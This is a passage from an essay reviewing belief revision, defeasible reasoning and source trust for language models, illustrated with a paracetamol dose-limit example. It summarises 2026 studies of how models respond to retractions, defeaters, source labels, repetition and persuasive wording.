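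### Reported changes that could not have happened

Katsuno and Mendelzon's update requires the reasoner to accept every reported change, even an impossible one. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must move a cup to a table and fill it, when the cup may be broken. This update can leave the reasoner believing that a broken cup is full of water.

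Credibility-limited update, which Fermé and colleagues developed, lists the worlds that could credibly follow from each starting world. Suppose a report says that a cup is now on the table and full. If the cup was already broken, no credible world has it full. One version of the method therefore has the reasoner conclude that the cup was intact. Another version keeps the possibility that it was broken but rejects the whole report in that case, so the broken cup stays where it was. Aravanis and Koutras let the reasoner accept part of the report, so a broken cup ends up on the table but empty.

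Suppose a website reports that the FDA has restored the 4 g limit for paracetamol. If the FDA never lowered the limit, it can't have restored it. A model could conclude that the FDA must have lowered the limit earlier, reject the report, or accept that the limit is 4 g while doubting the word "restored". The right choice depends on how reliable the website is and how sure the model is that the limit was never lowered, and these logics don't measure either of those things.

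### Guidance that changes because it was wrong

Revised medical guidance often reflects both a change in the rules and the correction of a mistake. Suppose new studies find that 4 g of paracetamol a day damages the liver, and a regulator cuts its limit to 3 g. The official limit has changed but the drug's effect on the liver has not, so the model should update its belief about the limit and revise its belief about the safe dose. An old label that gives 4 g is still an accurate record of the rule at the time, although it was wrong about safety. The model should use the old limit if a patient asks whether her doctor followed the guidance in 2009, but the new studies if she asks whether the dose could have harmed her.

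Other guidance changes because the world has changed. Doctors may stop recommending an antibiotic once bacteria become resistant to it, even though the earlier advice was right when they gave it. A company may also lower a drug's maximum dose to leave more room for patients' mistakes, as Johnson & Johnson seems to have done with Tylenol. That doesn't imply the old dose was harmful when taken correctly.

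A model that can't tell which of these has happened can consider a mistake and a change together. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, describe a method called filtering. The reasoner first adjusts her old beliefs for the changes that may have happened since, then conditions on what she observes:

new probability of *s′* ∝ P(observation | *s′*) × Σ [old probability of *s* × P(*s′* | *s*)]

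Here *s* is a possible state of the world at the earlier date, *s′* is a possible state now, and the sum covers every *s*. The symbol ∝ means that the reasoner then scales the results to add up to 100%.

The earlier leaflet, from a source prone to writing "3 g" by mistake, raised the model's confidence in that limit from 5% to about 30%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that regulators have cut the limit to 3 g since the model's training ended.

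| Explanation | Before the leaflet | After the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| The limit was already 3 g, so the stored belief was mistaken | 5% | 20% |
| Regulators have since changed the limit to 3 g | 9.5% | 38% |
| The limit isn't 3 g, so the leaflet is wrong | 85.5% | 42% |

The model should now be 58% confident that the limit is 3 g, and it should think it about twice as likely that the limit changed as that its old belief was mistaken. *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination* (2016) instead proposes mixing the results of revision and update according to a trade-off factor. Filtering seems preferable here because it needs only the chance of a change, which a model can estimate from how often such limits have changed before.

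For paracetamol, a 10% chance of a cut is probably too high, since the FDA's general limit is still 4 g fifteen years after Tylenol's changed. At 2%, the model should be only 37% confident in 3 g and should keep its own figure. The leaflet's wording could alter this if it pointed to a change ("New limit from March 2026") or a mistake ("corrects an error in the previous edition").

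## Evidence against a claim and evidence against its source

Suppose a language model learned from one edition of a leaflet that the paracetamol limit is 4 g. The next edition gives the limit as 3 g and warns that the previous edition contained misprints. The new figure is evidence against the 4 g claim (a rebutting defeater), while the warning is evidence against the source of that claim (an undercutting defeater).

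According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction, developing an idea of Roderick Chisholm's. He also worked out what to believe when something defeats a defeater, and built his rules into an AI program called OSCAR.

### Herbert, Simon and the swans

Reasoning is defeasible if new information can force someone to give up the conclusion while keeping all the premises. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells her that some are not. His word rebuts her argument because it is a reason to deny her conclusion. Next Simon, whom she thinks very reliable, tells her not to believe Herbert because he is incompetent. Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's testimony. She still has no doubt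 that Herbert said what he said, and he may be right by luck, but his saying it is no longer a good reason to believe it.

Rebutting is mutual, because the white swans are also a reason to think Herbert is wrong. Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's testimony, but undercutting goes in only one direction, so what Herbert said about swans doesn't count against Simon.

In Pollock's theory, an argument fails if an undefeated argument attacks it, and a conclusion stands if an undefeated argument supports it. Nobody has challenged Simon, so Herbert's testimony fails and the original conclusion about swans stands again. If she then learned that Simon had confused Herbert with someone else, Herbert's testimony would again count against that conclusion.

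These rules don't settle every case. Jones walks into a windowless room and reports that it is raining, then Smith walks in and reports that it isn't. If both are equally reliable, each report defeats the other, and Pollock concludes that the people inside should form no belief about the weather. If Jones is much more reliable, they should believe him. Pollock had difficulty building this into his theory. He later rejected his 1995 method for handling reasons of unequal strength, and was only tentative about its replacement.

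### Defeat in probabilities

The odds formula also works for unequal strengths. Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether a regulator has changed a rule. A website reports the change, and the probability that it would do so is 0.9 if the rule has changed and 0.1 if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the reader should be 90% confident that the rule has changed.

The reader then learns that the site's author tossed a coin to decide what to write. The site would have reported the change with probability 0.5 whether or not the change had happened, so its ratio is 1 and the reader's confidence returns to 50%. If there is only a 50% chance that the author tossed a coin, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.30, and the reader should be 70% confident.

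A rebutting report can push confidence below its starting point. If a better source denies the change, with a ratio of 1/27, the odds fall from 9 to 1/3 and the confidence to 25%. Undercutting can't do this alone, because it only takes away evidence for the claim. (News that the author is wrong nine times in ten would lower the confidence to 10%, but only by turning the report into evidence against the claim.)

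The difference matters most when more than one piece of evidence supports a belief. The table compares a reader with one such report to a reader with two independent ones.

| What the reader has learned | Confidence with one supporting report | Confidence with two |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing against the reports | 90% | 99% |
| One report was a coin toss | 50% | 90% |
| A better source denies the claim (ratio 1/27) | 25% | 75% |
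| The better source's denial was itself a coin toss | 90% | 99% |

The last row is Pollock's reinstatement: undercutting the denial restores the original confidence.

Pollock himself rejected this approach. He imagined someone who takes 100 objects out of a barrel and is 95% sure of each that it is an apple. If justification worked like probability, she should be only 0.6% confident that she has 100 apples. Pollock thought this was absurd because it would mean she couldn't count them. But if she is independently wrong about one object in twenty, she probably has about 95 apples, so the low figure seems correct. Most people feel sure of their count because they are far more than 95% sure of each apple. His other objection, that nobody could store all the probabilities required, is stronger, though Bayesian networks reduce how many are needed.

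### Breaking the tie between a document and a memory

A leaflet that gives 3 g and a model's stored belief in 4 g rebut each other, like Jones and Smith. Each is an equally direct reason to think the other is wrong. If one is stronger, the model should lean towards it. But the contradiction alone doesn't justify rejecting either one, because it would equally justify rejecting the other.

Suppose the model's memory favours a limit of 4 g by 9 to 1 and the leaflet favours 3 g by 9 to 1. Ignoring other values, the model should be 50% confident in each. If it then learns that the leaflet comes from a satirical site, the leaflet's ratio falls to 1 to 1 and the model should be 90% confident in 4 g. If it instead learns that its training ended so long ago that its remembered figure is no evidence of the current limit, the memory's ratio falls to 1 to 1 and the model should be 90% confident in 3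 g. If it learns both, it should return to 50% confidence in each and needs another source.

An undercutter must be relevant to the claim in question. An old training cutoff gives a model reason to doubt its belief about who runs a company, but not about when Michael Jordan was born. The undercutter must also be independent of the conflict between the document and the model's own knowledge, or the model will count its stored figure twice, as Fricker warned. Preemption fits the same scheme, since Grundmann treats an authority's word as a reason to think one has weighed one's own evidence badly.

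Models can find undercutters for documents more easily than for their own memories, because they can seldom recover who wrote the text a memory came from, or when. But a model whose prompt contains today's date still has a normative defeater for its old beliefs about facts that can change, because it ought to doubt them even if it never works out how old they are.

### Withdrawing one of two reasons

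Suppose a regulator recalls, over an incorrect sodium figure, a leaflet that gave 4 g. A model should trust that leaflet less but keep 4 g, since other labels still support it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether models can keep a conclusion after losing one of the reasons for it.

In the simplest task, a model must choose among three candidates with different scores. The rule is to pick the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. The model is told that B has priority and correctly picks B. The next message withdraws the statement "B has priority" and asks again. The answer should stay the same in the half of cases where B also has the highest score, and change in the other half, where another candidate does.

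Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters all got the first question right. After the withdrawal, they were right on 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but on only 46.7% of those where it should stay. A model that ruled out its previous choice and took the best of the others would score 100% and 0% respectively. The models seem to have done something like this about half the time, treating the loss of a reason for B as a reason against B. Some of their written explanations appear to exclude the candidate who lost priority.

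The wording may explain part of the result. In ordinary conversation, someone who withdraws a statement and immediately repeats the question often expects a new answer. Accuracy also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 91.1% of the cases where the answer should stay the same, while Qwen3-14B was right on 17.1% of them, fewer than the smaller Qwen3-4B (29.2%).

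Park and colleagues also adapted three existing reasoning tests. In an example from ProofWriter, Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. If someone withdraws "Anne is blue", it still follows that Anne is quiet, because she is kind. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy, with and without a brief written explanation before the answer.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay: direct / with reasoning | Answer should change: direct / with reasoning |
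|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% / 74.5% | 93.1% / 91.8% |
| Tracking where people are (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% / 79.8% | 56.4% / 80.1% |
| Logical inference (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% / 53.5% | 81.3% / 80.9% |
| Facts and rules (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% / 41.2% | 42.3% / 58.4% |

Reasoning helped on every task when the answer should stay, but a quarter of the answers to the easiest task were still wrong. The FOLIO figures need some care because every answer that should change there changes to "unknown". A model that replied "unknown" after any withdrawal would score well when the answer should change and very badly when it should stay.

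Instructions helped only a little. On five of the models, telling them to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should stay the same, and general advice to be careful raised it by 1.4 points. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) helped much more, with average gains of 31.5 to 53.2 points depending on the task. But models trained only on choosing candidates improved by just 2 to 6 points on the other tasks, and Llama got 10.8 points worse at FOLIO. These models may have learned how this puzzle works more than how to reassess evidence.

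### Holding on to an earlier answer

In another experiment, models mostly erred in the opposite direction. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models general rules that allow exceptions, then revealed further facts one at a time. After each fact, the model had to say whether a certain claim was true and, in the tasks about rules and exceptions, whether the fact had strengthened the claim, weakened it or made no difference. A program computed the correct answers.

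Sadhu and colleagues looked at the turns where a model had just accepted the claim, and compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the claim with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. They tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, on two types of task. In 17 of the 19 comparisons, the models were significantly more accurate after a supporting fact. On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 was right 97% of the time after a supporting fact and 3.5% of the time after a defeating one.

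Some models recognised the defeating evidence but kept their answer. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the claim, but judged the claim itself correctly only 20.3% of the time. These two responses can be consistent, since evidence can lower confidence in a claim from 99% to 75% and still leave it probable. In this test, however, the new fact defeated the claim outright.

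Sadhu and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, a tendency to accept evidence for one's existing beliefs and resist evidence against them. A model that always repeated its last answer could produce the same numbers, because it would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one. The gap also varies with the task and the amount of reasoning. GPT-5-mini showed almost no gap on questions about which properties a kind of thing inherits from a broader kind. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B's gap on rules with exceptions shrank from 67 percentage points to less than one.

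The order of the questions mattered too. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the new fact before asking whether the claim was true, Gemma 4 31B recognised only 26.4% of defeating facts as weakening, down from 97.0%. The mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which had shown no gap, showed one of 26 points.

So models abandoned justified answers in one experiment and kept defeated ones in the other. The difference may lie in how explicitly the new information signals that the answer should change. Park and colleagues named the model's reason and withdrew it, whereas Sadhu and colleagues added a fact and left the model to work out what followed. Some other evidence suggests that models respond to how an update sounds. When a claim had already failed, Llama 3.1 70B wrongly labelled a negative-sounding but irrelevant new fact as weakening the claim 83.9% of the time.

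### Telling kinds of defeat apart

In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models can identify what has defeated a claim. Their benchmark has twelve tasks of 120 problems each, written mostly in symbols. In the diagnosis task, the model sees a set of premises and rules and a claim that they fail to justify. It has to find every point where the support fails, name what defeats it, and label the attack as rebutting, undercutting or undermining. Undermining attacks a premise. For example, if a reader infers a limit of 3 g from a leaflet, finding that the leaflet actually gives 8 g would undermine the inference. In some problems, the model must also recognize that a defeater still stands because something else defeated its attacker.

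Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a completely correct diagnosis on 60.8% of problems. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 57.5%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 50.8% and GPT-OSS-120B 20.0%. Diagnosis was Gemini 3.8 Flash's weakest of the twelve tasks; it solved 82.4% of the benchmark overall.

Complete success is a strict measure, because an answer that misses one attack counts as a failure. With partial credit, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.6 out of 100 on diagnosis, so it found most of the attacks. A failed answer may have confused undercutting with rebutting or overlooked one of several attacks, so these figures don't directly measure how often models confuse the two.

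Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on fresh problems of this kind. Its success across the twelve tasks rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, mostly because it got better at constructing arguments that defeat or defend a claim. On Belief-R, a separate test in ordinary language, it almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence called for it, before or after training.

### Undercutting a memory

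All three experiments put the relevant evidence in the prompt. Park and colleagues' candidates are fictional, Sadhu and colleagues used invented words so that stored knowledge couldn't help, and a typical claim in ArgGYM has a name like "ko9". The experiments test whether a model can work out what defeats what, but not whether it applies that reasoning to what it learned in training.

Doing so may be harder, because a model can find a withdrawn sentence in its prompt and disregard it, but it has no list of the texts behind a stored belief. If it learns that one textbook gave the wrong paracetamol limit, it can't look up how much of its confidence in 4 g came from that book and has to estimate it. Since many labels and health services give the same figure, it should usually keep 4 g. Park and colleagues' results suggest that a model might drop it too readily. Sadhu and colleagues' results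 suggest that a model might instead acknowledge that its training is out of date but still give the old figure.

A tester could look for both mistakes by choosing questions on which a model, after reading a contrary page, is about equally confident in its own answer and the page's. The tester would then add a note saying either that the page is satire or that the texts the model learned from are known to be unreliable on this subject. If each note removes all the support for the answer it concerns, the two notes should move the model's confidence in its own answer equally far in opposite directions. A further message saying that the note was a mistake should return that confidence to about 50%. A model that responded to notes about the page but not to notes about its training would be treating its memory as evidence that nothing could undercut.

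## Judging a document by what it says or by where it comes from

A model that learns a website is satirical has reason to doubt whatever the site claims. It is less clear whether an improbable claim is a reason to doubt the site that makes it. Suppose an unfamiliar site gives the paracetamol limit as 3 g, and a model is confident that it is 4 g. On a content-based view of trust, the model should also trust the site less about ibuprofen, because reliable sources seldom make improbable claims. On a provenance-based view, trust should depend on where the document comes from (its author, publisher, date and route to the reader) and on how often the source has been right before. Fricker leans towards provenance, since she wants hearers to judge the speaker before they consider how incredible the claim is.

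### How a surprising claim lowers trust

In a simple model by Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either reliable or random. A reliable source makes a claim if and only if the claim is true, while a random one makes it with a fixed probability whether or not it is true. The reader doesn't know which kind of source she has.

Suppose a website reports that regulators have changed a rule. The reader's prior credence in the change is 5%, she is 70% confident that the site is reliable, and a random site would report the change half the time. The probability of the report is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85 if the rule has changed, and 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 if it hasn't. Its overall probability is therefore 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.185. After the report:

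credence in the change = (0.05 × 0.85) / 0.185 ≈ 23%

trust in the site = (0.70 × 0.05) / 0.185 ≈ 19%

So the report makes the reader more confident in the change but much less confident in the site. The reader expects that a reliable site would have made this report only 5% of the time, and a random one 50% of the time. In general, a report lowers trust in its source only if a random source would be more likely to make the claim than the claim is to be true.

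| Chance that a random source would make the claim | Credence in the claim after the report | Trust in the source after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 19% |
| 9% (one of eleven possible values) | 58% | 56% |
| 5% | 72% | 70% |
| 1% | 92% | 92% |

In the last row, the report raises trust in its source, because a source that ignored the truth would rarely have picked a claim with a 5% chance of being right. An exact figure therefore lowers trust in its source less than an equally surprising yes-or-no claim does.

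The model also supports part of Fricker's warning. The 23% is based on the reader's original trust of 70%. If she first cut her trust to 19% because the claim was surprising, and then used 19% to assess the same claim, she would get only 7%, because she would have counted her prior twice. But 7% is the correct figure for a different, equally surprising claim from the same site. So a reader can trust a source less because it made a surprising claim, as long as she applies the lower trust only to the source's other claims.

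If a second, independent site that the reader initially trusted as much as the first also reports the change, her credence in the change rises to 63%, and her trust in the first site goes back up to 52%.

### When the reader is the one who is wrong

The philosopher Erik Olsson's model also allows for a source that is wrong more often than right, whose reports are evidence against what they state. Suppose a reader gives the truth only a 5% chance on each of three unrelated subjects. She expects a source to be right 67% of the time, though she is quite unsure of this figure. The source then tells her the truth about all three subjects. Her estimate of its reliability falls to 52% after the first report and to 42% after the second. She now expects the source to be wrong more often than not, so the third true report lowers her credence in the truth from 5% to 3.7%.

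Her calculation uses the starting uncertainty about trust that von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) gave their simulated reasoners in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*. Her arithmetic is correct, but she judges the source by beliefs that the source was correcting. A language model with outdated knowledge would be in the same position when it reads an accurate new page from a regulator.

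Simulations suggest that judging sources this way often doesn't improve accuracy. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, studied how misjudging the quality of evidence harms reasoners. Von Sydow and colleagues summarise results in which isolated reasoners who adjusted their trust in a source based on their beliefs ended up about as accurate as reasoners who never adjusted it, and slightly less accurate when the source was good. Adjusting trust helped somewhat when the reasoners started with accurate priors.

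Von Sydow and colleagues then simulated groups of 50 reasoners, some of whom could talk to each other, over 50 rounds. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, groups that adjusted their trust approached the truth faster at first, but groups with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs, the trust-adjusting groups split into stable camps with opposite beliefs, even though no reasoner had any motive to be biased, because each camp had come to treat the other's reports as evidence for its own side. Olsson's model updates belief and trust separately after each report on the same question, a shortcut that might do worse than a full calculation. The shortcut makes no difference for the reader with three mistaken beliefs, who was reading about separate subjects.

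Von Sydow and colleagues cite *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that people do adjust their trust in this way.

It is safer to change trust in a source only when an outcome is known. We can measure a pregnancy test's reliability, for example, by comparing its results with who turns out to be pregnant. If the reader with 67% trust had checked 20 of the source's earlier claims and found 18 of them right, her trust would have risen to 87%. A claim she gave a 5% chance of being true would then lower it only to 84%. Counting surprising claims against a source therefore makes little difference when the source has a good checked record.

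The drawback is that somebody has to know the outcomes. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that the reader believes even a "final" outcome because of other evidence. For a language model, that evidence is mostly more documents.

### What a dishonest writer can change

Writers have more control over a page's content than over who publishes it. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a memory system for AI agents that estimates each statement's reliability from its wording, so a firm statement counts for more than a hedged one. On a test with contradictory and outdated statements, the system scored 100, while one that kept only the latest statement scored 67. But the system also assigned a reliability of 0.96 to a false statement that an attacker had phrased confidently.

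Singh proposes rating a statement by its source and by its content, then using the lower rating, so that wording can reduce trust but never raise it above what the source deserves. When an attacker flooded the memory with false statements, the attack succeeded 0% of the time against this rule and every time against simpler systems. The rule requires tracing each statement to its origin, since a trusted site may repeat something from an untrusted one. Singh describes this tracing but hasn't built it. The rule also protects a reader who is too easily persuaded by confident falsehoods, but it wouldn't help one who mistakenly rates true claims as implausible.

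### Source labels and repetition

Language models' answers depend partly on the source of a claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the birth date of an invented person. The people, places and sources were all fictional, so the models couldn't answer from stored knowledge. They measured how much adding source names to the tables changed the probability a model gave each answer.

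All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked first overall. This is reasonable, since the agencies were bodies such as civil registries, which should have accurate records of birth dates. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which is harder to defend.

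Schuster and colleagues found that repetition reversed the ranking of sources. They set a government table against one from a social media user, the least trusted kind of source, and varied how they presented the social media side.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Twice, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Twice, from the same user | 30.0 points |
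| Once, with both users named as sources | 6.2 points |

An ideal reasoner would give the second user's agreement some weight and the same user's repetition none. The models did nearly the reverse. They responded to seeing the text again, but barely to a second user's agreement. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore mere repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and telling it to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by 78 to 79%, but in one comparison the model also lost about a quarter of its original preference for government sources.

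### Style and statistics

The wording of a claim can matter more than it should. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a falsehood such as "the capital of France is London", and expressed each falsehood in 19 ways. They counted how often a model accepted the falsehood and rejected the fact it had previously known. They analysed 16 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

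Some of the differences were sensible. Models were less likely to accept a claim that the speaker hedged with "might" or presented as a brother's belief, and more likely to accept one credited to an authority. But commands ("Remember that...") and sentences worded as if for a small child were unusually persuasive, though neither wording is evidence that a claim is true. "Suppose that..." was persuasive too, but a model that answers as if the supposition were true may only be doing what the user wants. The larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer of the falsehoods overall.

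Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models detect when a source's numbers are impossible. The models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed, then gave their own estimates. In one scenario, an analyst who had studied 2,400 customer accounts put a company's customer retention at 75%. The same models saw the analyst give a plausible margin of uncertainty, 72% to 78%, in some trials and a margin of 74.97% to 75.03% in others. The narrower margin would have required data from millions of accounts. Pradhan and Goley scored each answer on a scale from 0 (the model went with the other sources) to 1 (it adopted the analyst's figure).

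When only the analyst disagreed, adding valid statistics to a description of the method increased the influence of the analyst's figure. Impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much, averaged over six models and three subjects. When asked to review the analyst's message by itself, all six models identified the impossibly narrow range at least 95% of the time. In the chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the range in its reasoning 29% of the time, and still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases. In one answer, it called the range "impossibly narrow" and then listed the analyst's figure among the "credible" ones.

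Models did discount one kind of bad content. When the analyst described a method that made no sense for the task, the message had little more influence than a bare claim.

Pradhan and Goley also varied seniority and conflicts of interest. Presenting the boss as a senior partner made no difference on average, and disclosing conflicts of interest moved the score by only 0.018, compared with 0.445 for going from a bare claim to a full method with statistics. The small effects of seniority and conflicts are weaker evidence than they look, because the senior partner offered only a personal impression, which deserves little weight at any rank, and many of the "conflicts" were oblique. In one, the analyst's model was the one that had "predicted the spring surge" in an epidemic, which could easily be read as a recommendation. A plain statement that the analyst would profit from a high figure might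 have had more effect.

The researchers then gave the models a list of the relevant checks, including whether the precision was consistent with the sample size. They conclude that the list produced blanket scepticism, though their figures allow a more favourable reading.

| Model | Influence of impossible statistics: before / after checklist | Influence of valid statistics: before / after checklist |
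|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.28 | 0.68 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.19 | 0.72 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.26 | 0.58 / 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.81 |

Several models lost some trust in good evidence. But the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six, and GPT-5.4's trust in the valid ones fell very little. So the checklist made the models somewhat better at telling the two apart, although nobody could write one this specific without knowing in advance what was wrong.

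### Knowing which source is better and using it

A model may misjudge a source, or judge it correctly and then ignore the judgement. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these failures with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them what figure a news site gave, and asked again. The figure was either the true value or that value multiplied or divided by two or three. The 132 sites were real, and varied independently in popularity and in how professionals rated their reliability.

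The models hardly distinguished between reliable and unreliable sites. When two sites made the same claim in answer to the same question, models shifted their answers more for the more reliable site 51 to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The correlation between the size of the shift and the site's reliability was 0.03 overall, compared with 0.07 for its popularity. Telling two of the models that the site had verifiably published the figure made no real difference, so the result wasn't just due to doubt about whether the site had published it. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures and away from false ones, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

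To find out why, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the professional ones, so they were only partly accurate. The size of the changes in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their *own* ratings, which means they used those ratings only partly. Inaccurate ratings and the failure to use them fully therefore both contribute. The 0.46 may exaggerate the second failure, because a sensible change also depends on how far the new figure is from the old one, so even an ideal reasoner would score below 1. Rating the sites first raised the correlation between the size of the changes and the professional ratings, but only to 0.09.

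A news site's general reputation may also be a poor guide to whether it is right about, say, the teacher-to-pupil ratio in Angola in 1984. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, avoided this problem by stating how accurate the source was. They gave small models four-option multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. A source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so its hint should have no effect, and a hint from a worse source should make the answer it names less likely.

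Two models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved towards the hinted answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero. By Bayes' rule, a source that is right 95% of the time should multiply the odds of its answer by a factor 361 times as large as one that is right 5% of the time. The actual ratio was about 4.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. Hints from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds of the hinted answer by about half on average, and hints from the user's dog raised them much more. The models could respond to a hint against an option, since both moved away from an answer when a professor said it was not correct. They have only about two billion parameters, and larger models may use stated accuracy better.

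Earlier work also found a gap between how models rate sources and how they use them. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models controversial yes-or-no questions with one paragraph on each side, in both orders, and recorded which paragraph the answer followed. The paragraphs that the answers followed correlated little with those the same models rated convincing when asked directly. In 2026, Schuster and colleagues found closer agreement when they asked models which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the models' behaviour but stronger, and in 38 it was reversed.

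### Records that apply to some subjects

A good record on one subject may mean little on another. In Guan's river-forecast experiment, models read 20 weeks of forecasts from two villagers, one of whom had been right 18 times and the other 10. One of the two then explained a local event by either a natural cause or a spirit. For instance, the villager blamed a summer fever on goat pens or on the spirits of a burial ground.

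Five of the six models gave natural explanations 18 to 30 percentage points more credence if they came from the better forecaster. For spiritual explanations, the difference was never more than 6 points, partly because the models started out giving spirits almost no chance. But when Guan asked them to answer as villagers in a place where spirits exist, four of those five models still gave the forecasting record more weight for natural explanations. If anything, the 18 to 30 points may be too large, since skill at predicting a river is weak evidence of knowing what causes fevers.

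Guan also had the better forecaster explain the successful forecasts. When the forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, the advantage on *natural* explanations fell by 5 to 18 points in all six models, even though the log of forecasts was the same. This is close to what Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts, which is that an implausible statement lowers trust in its source on other subjects. The drop is also defensible on other grounds, because reading a measuring post is a method that might help with other questions, while listening to spirits probably isn't.

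Models also tend to find a statement more credible when its vocabulary suits the speaker, even if the statement can't be true because it has no meaning. Guan showed models meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had found such statements more credible from the scientist (4.34 versus 3.69 on a seven-point scale), but the models found them more credible from the spiritual leader in 10 of 12 tests. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, still without meaning, the models favoured the physicist in 10 of the 12 tests.

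### What each side can claim

Defenders of provenance can point out that models respond strongly to features of a text that any writer can easily change, such as repetition, commands and a technical style. They can also cite the simulations, in which a reader with false beliefs can learn to distrust the sources that would correct them. But models receive provenance as text too, so a writer can forge it. Models also make poor use of what they know about sources, so giving them a name or an accuracy figure isn't enough to make them weigh it properly.

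The impossible statistics give defenders of judging by content a good reply. The analyst's name and position gave no sign of the error, but models could find it by reading the message alone. This kind of check avoids the danger found in the simulations, because whether 2,400 accounts can support so narrow a range doesn't depend on what the reader believes about the company. A model should therefore count internal errors heavily against a source. It should count mere disagreement with its stored knowledge much less, and less still if the source has a good record that somebody has checked.

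Suppose a leaflet lists 438 mg of sodium for one paracetamol tablet and also for eight. Arithmetic alone shows that at least one figure is wrong, so the model should trust the leaflet's other figures less, including its dose limit. If the leaflet's only oddity is a dose limit of 3 g, the model has much less reason to doubt the rest of the page.

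## Sources and search tools that select what is shown

An error-free leaflet from a company with an accurate record can still mislead, because the company chose what to put in it. A reader should ask how likely she would have been to see this leaflet if the product were good, and how likely if it weren't. The answer depends on how the company chooses what to show as well as on the facts.

### Three favourable trials out of ten

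Suppose a company has run ten trials of a new painkiller against a dummy pill. A good painkiller wins 70% of such trials, and a useless one wins 50% by luck. The company's web page accurately describes three of them, all wins for the painkiller. Before reading the page, a language model gives even odds that the painkiller is good.

If the model takes the three results at face value, each one multiplies the odds by 0.70 / 0.50, or 1.4. The odds become 1.4³, or about 2.7 to 1, so the model is 73% confident that the painkiller is good.

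But suppose the company would show exactly three favourable results whenever it had at least three. A good painkiller wins at least three trials out of ten 99.8% of the time, and a useless one does so 94.5% of the time. The page would almost certainly look the same in either case, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.06 and the model should be 51% confident that the painkiller is good.

If the company instead shows every favourable result, the other seven trials must have failed. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. The odds are then 1.4³ × 0.6⁷, or about 0.077, and the model should be 7% confident. That figure depends on the number of trials as well as on the company's policy for choosing which results to show.

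| Trials the company ran | Credence if it shows three favourable results whenever it can | Credence if it shows every favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 68% | 62% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | 51% | 7% |

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) uses the term "naive belief" for a belief based only on the results shown. This belief can differ from what the reader should believe once she suspects the sender has concealed something.

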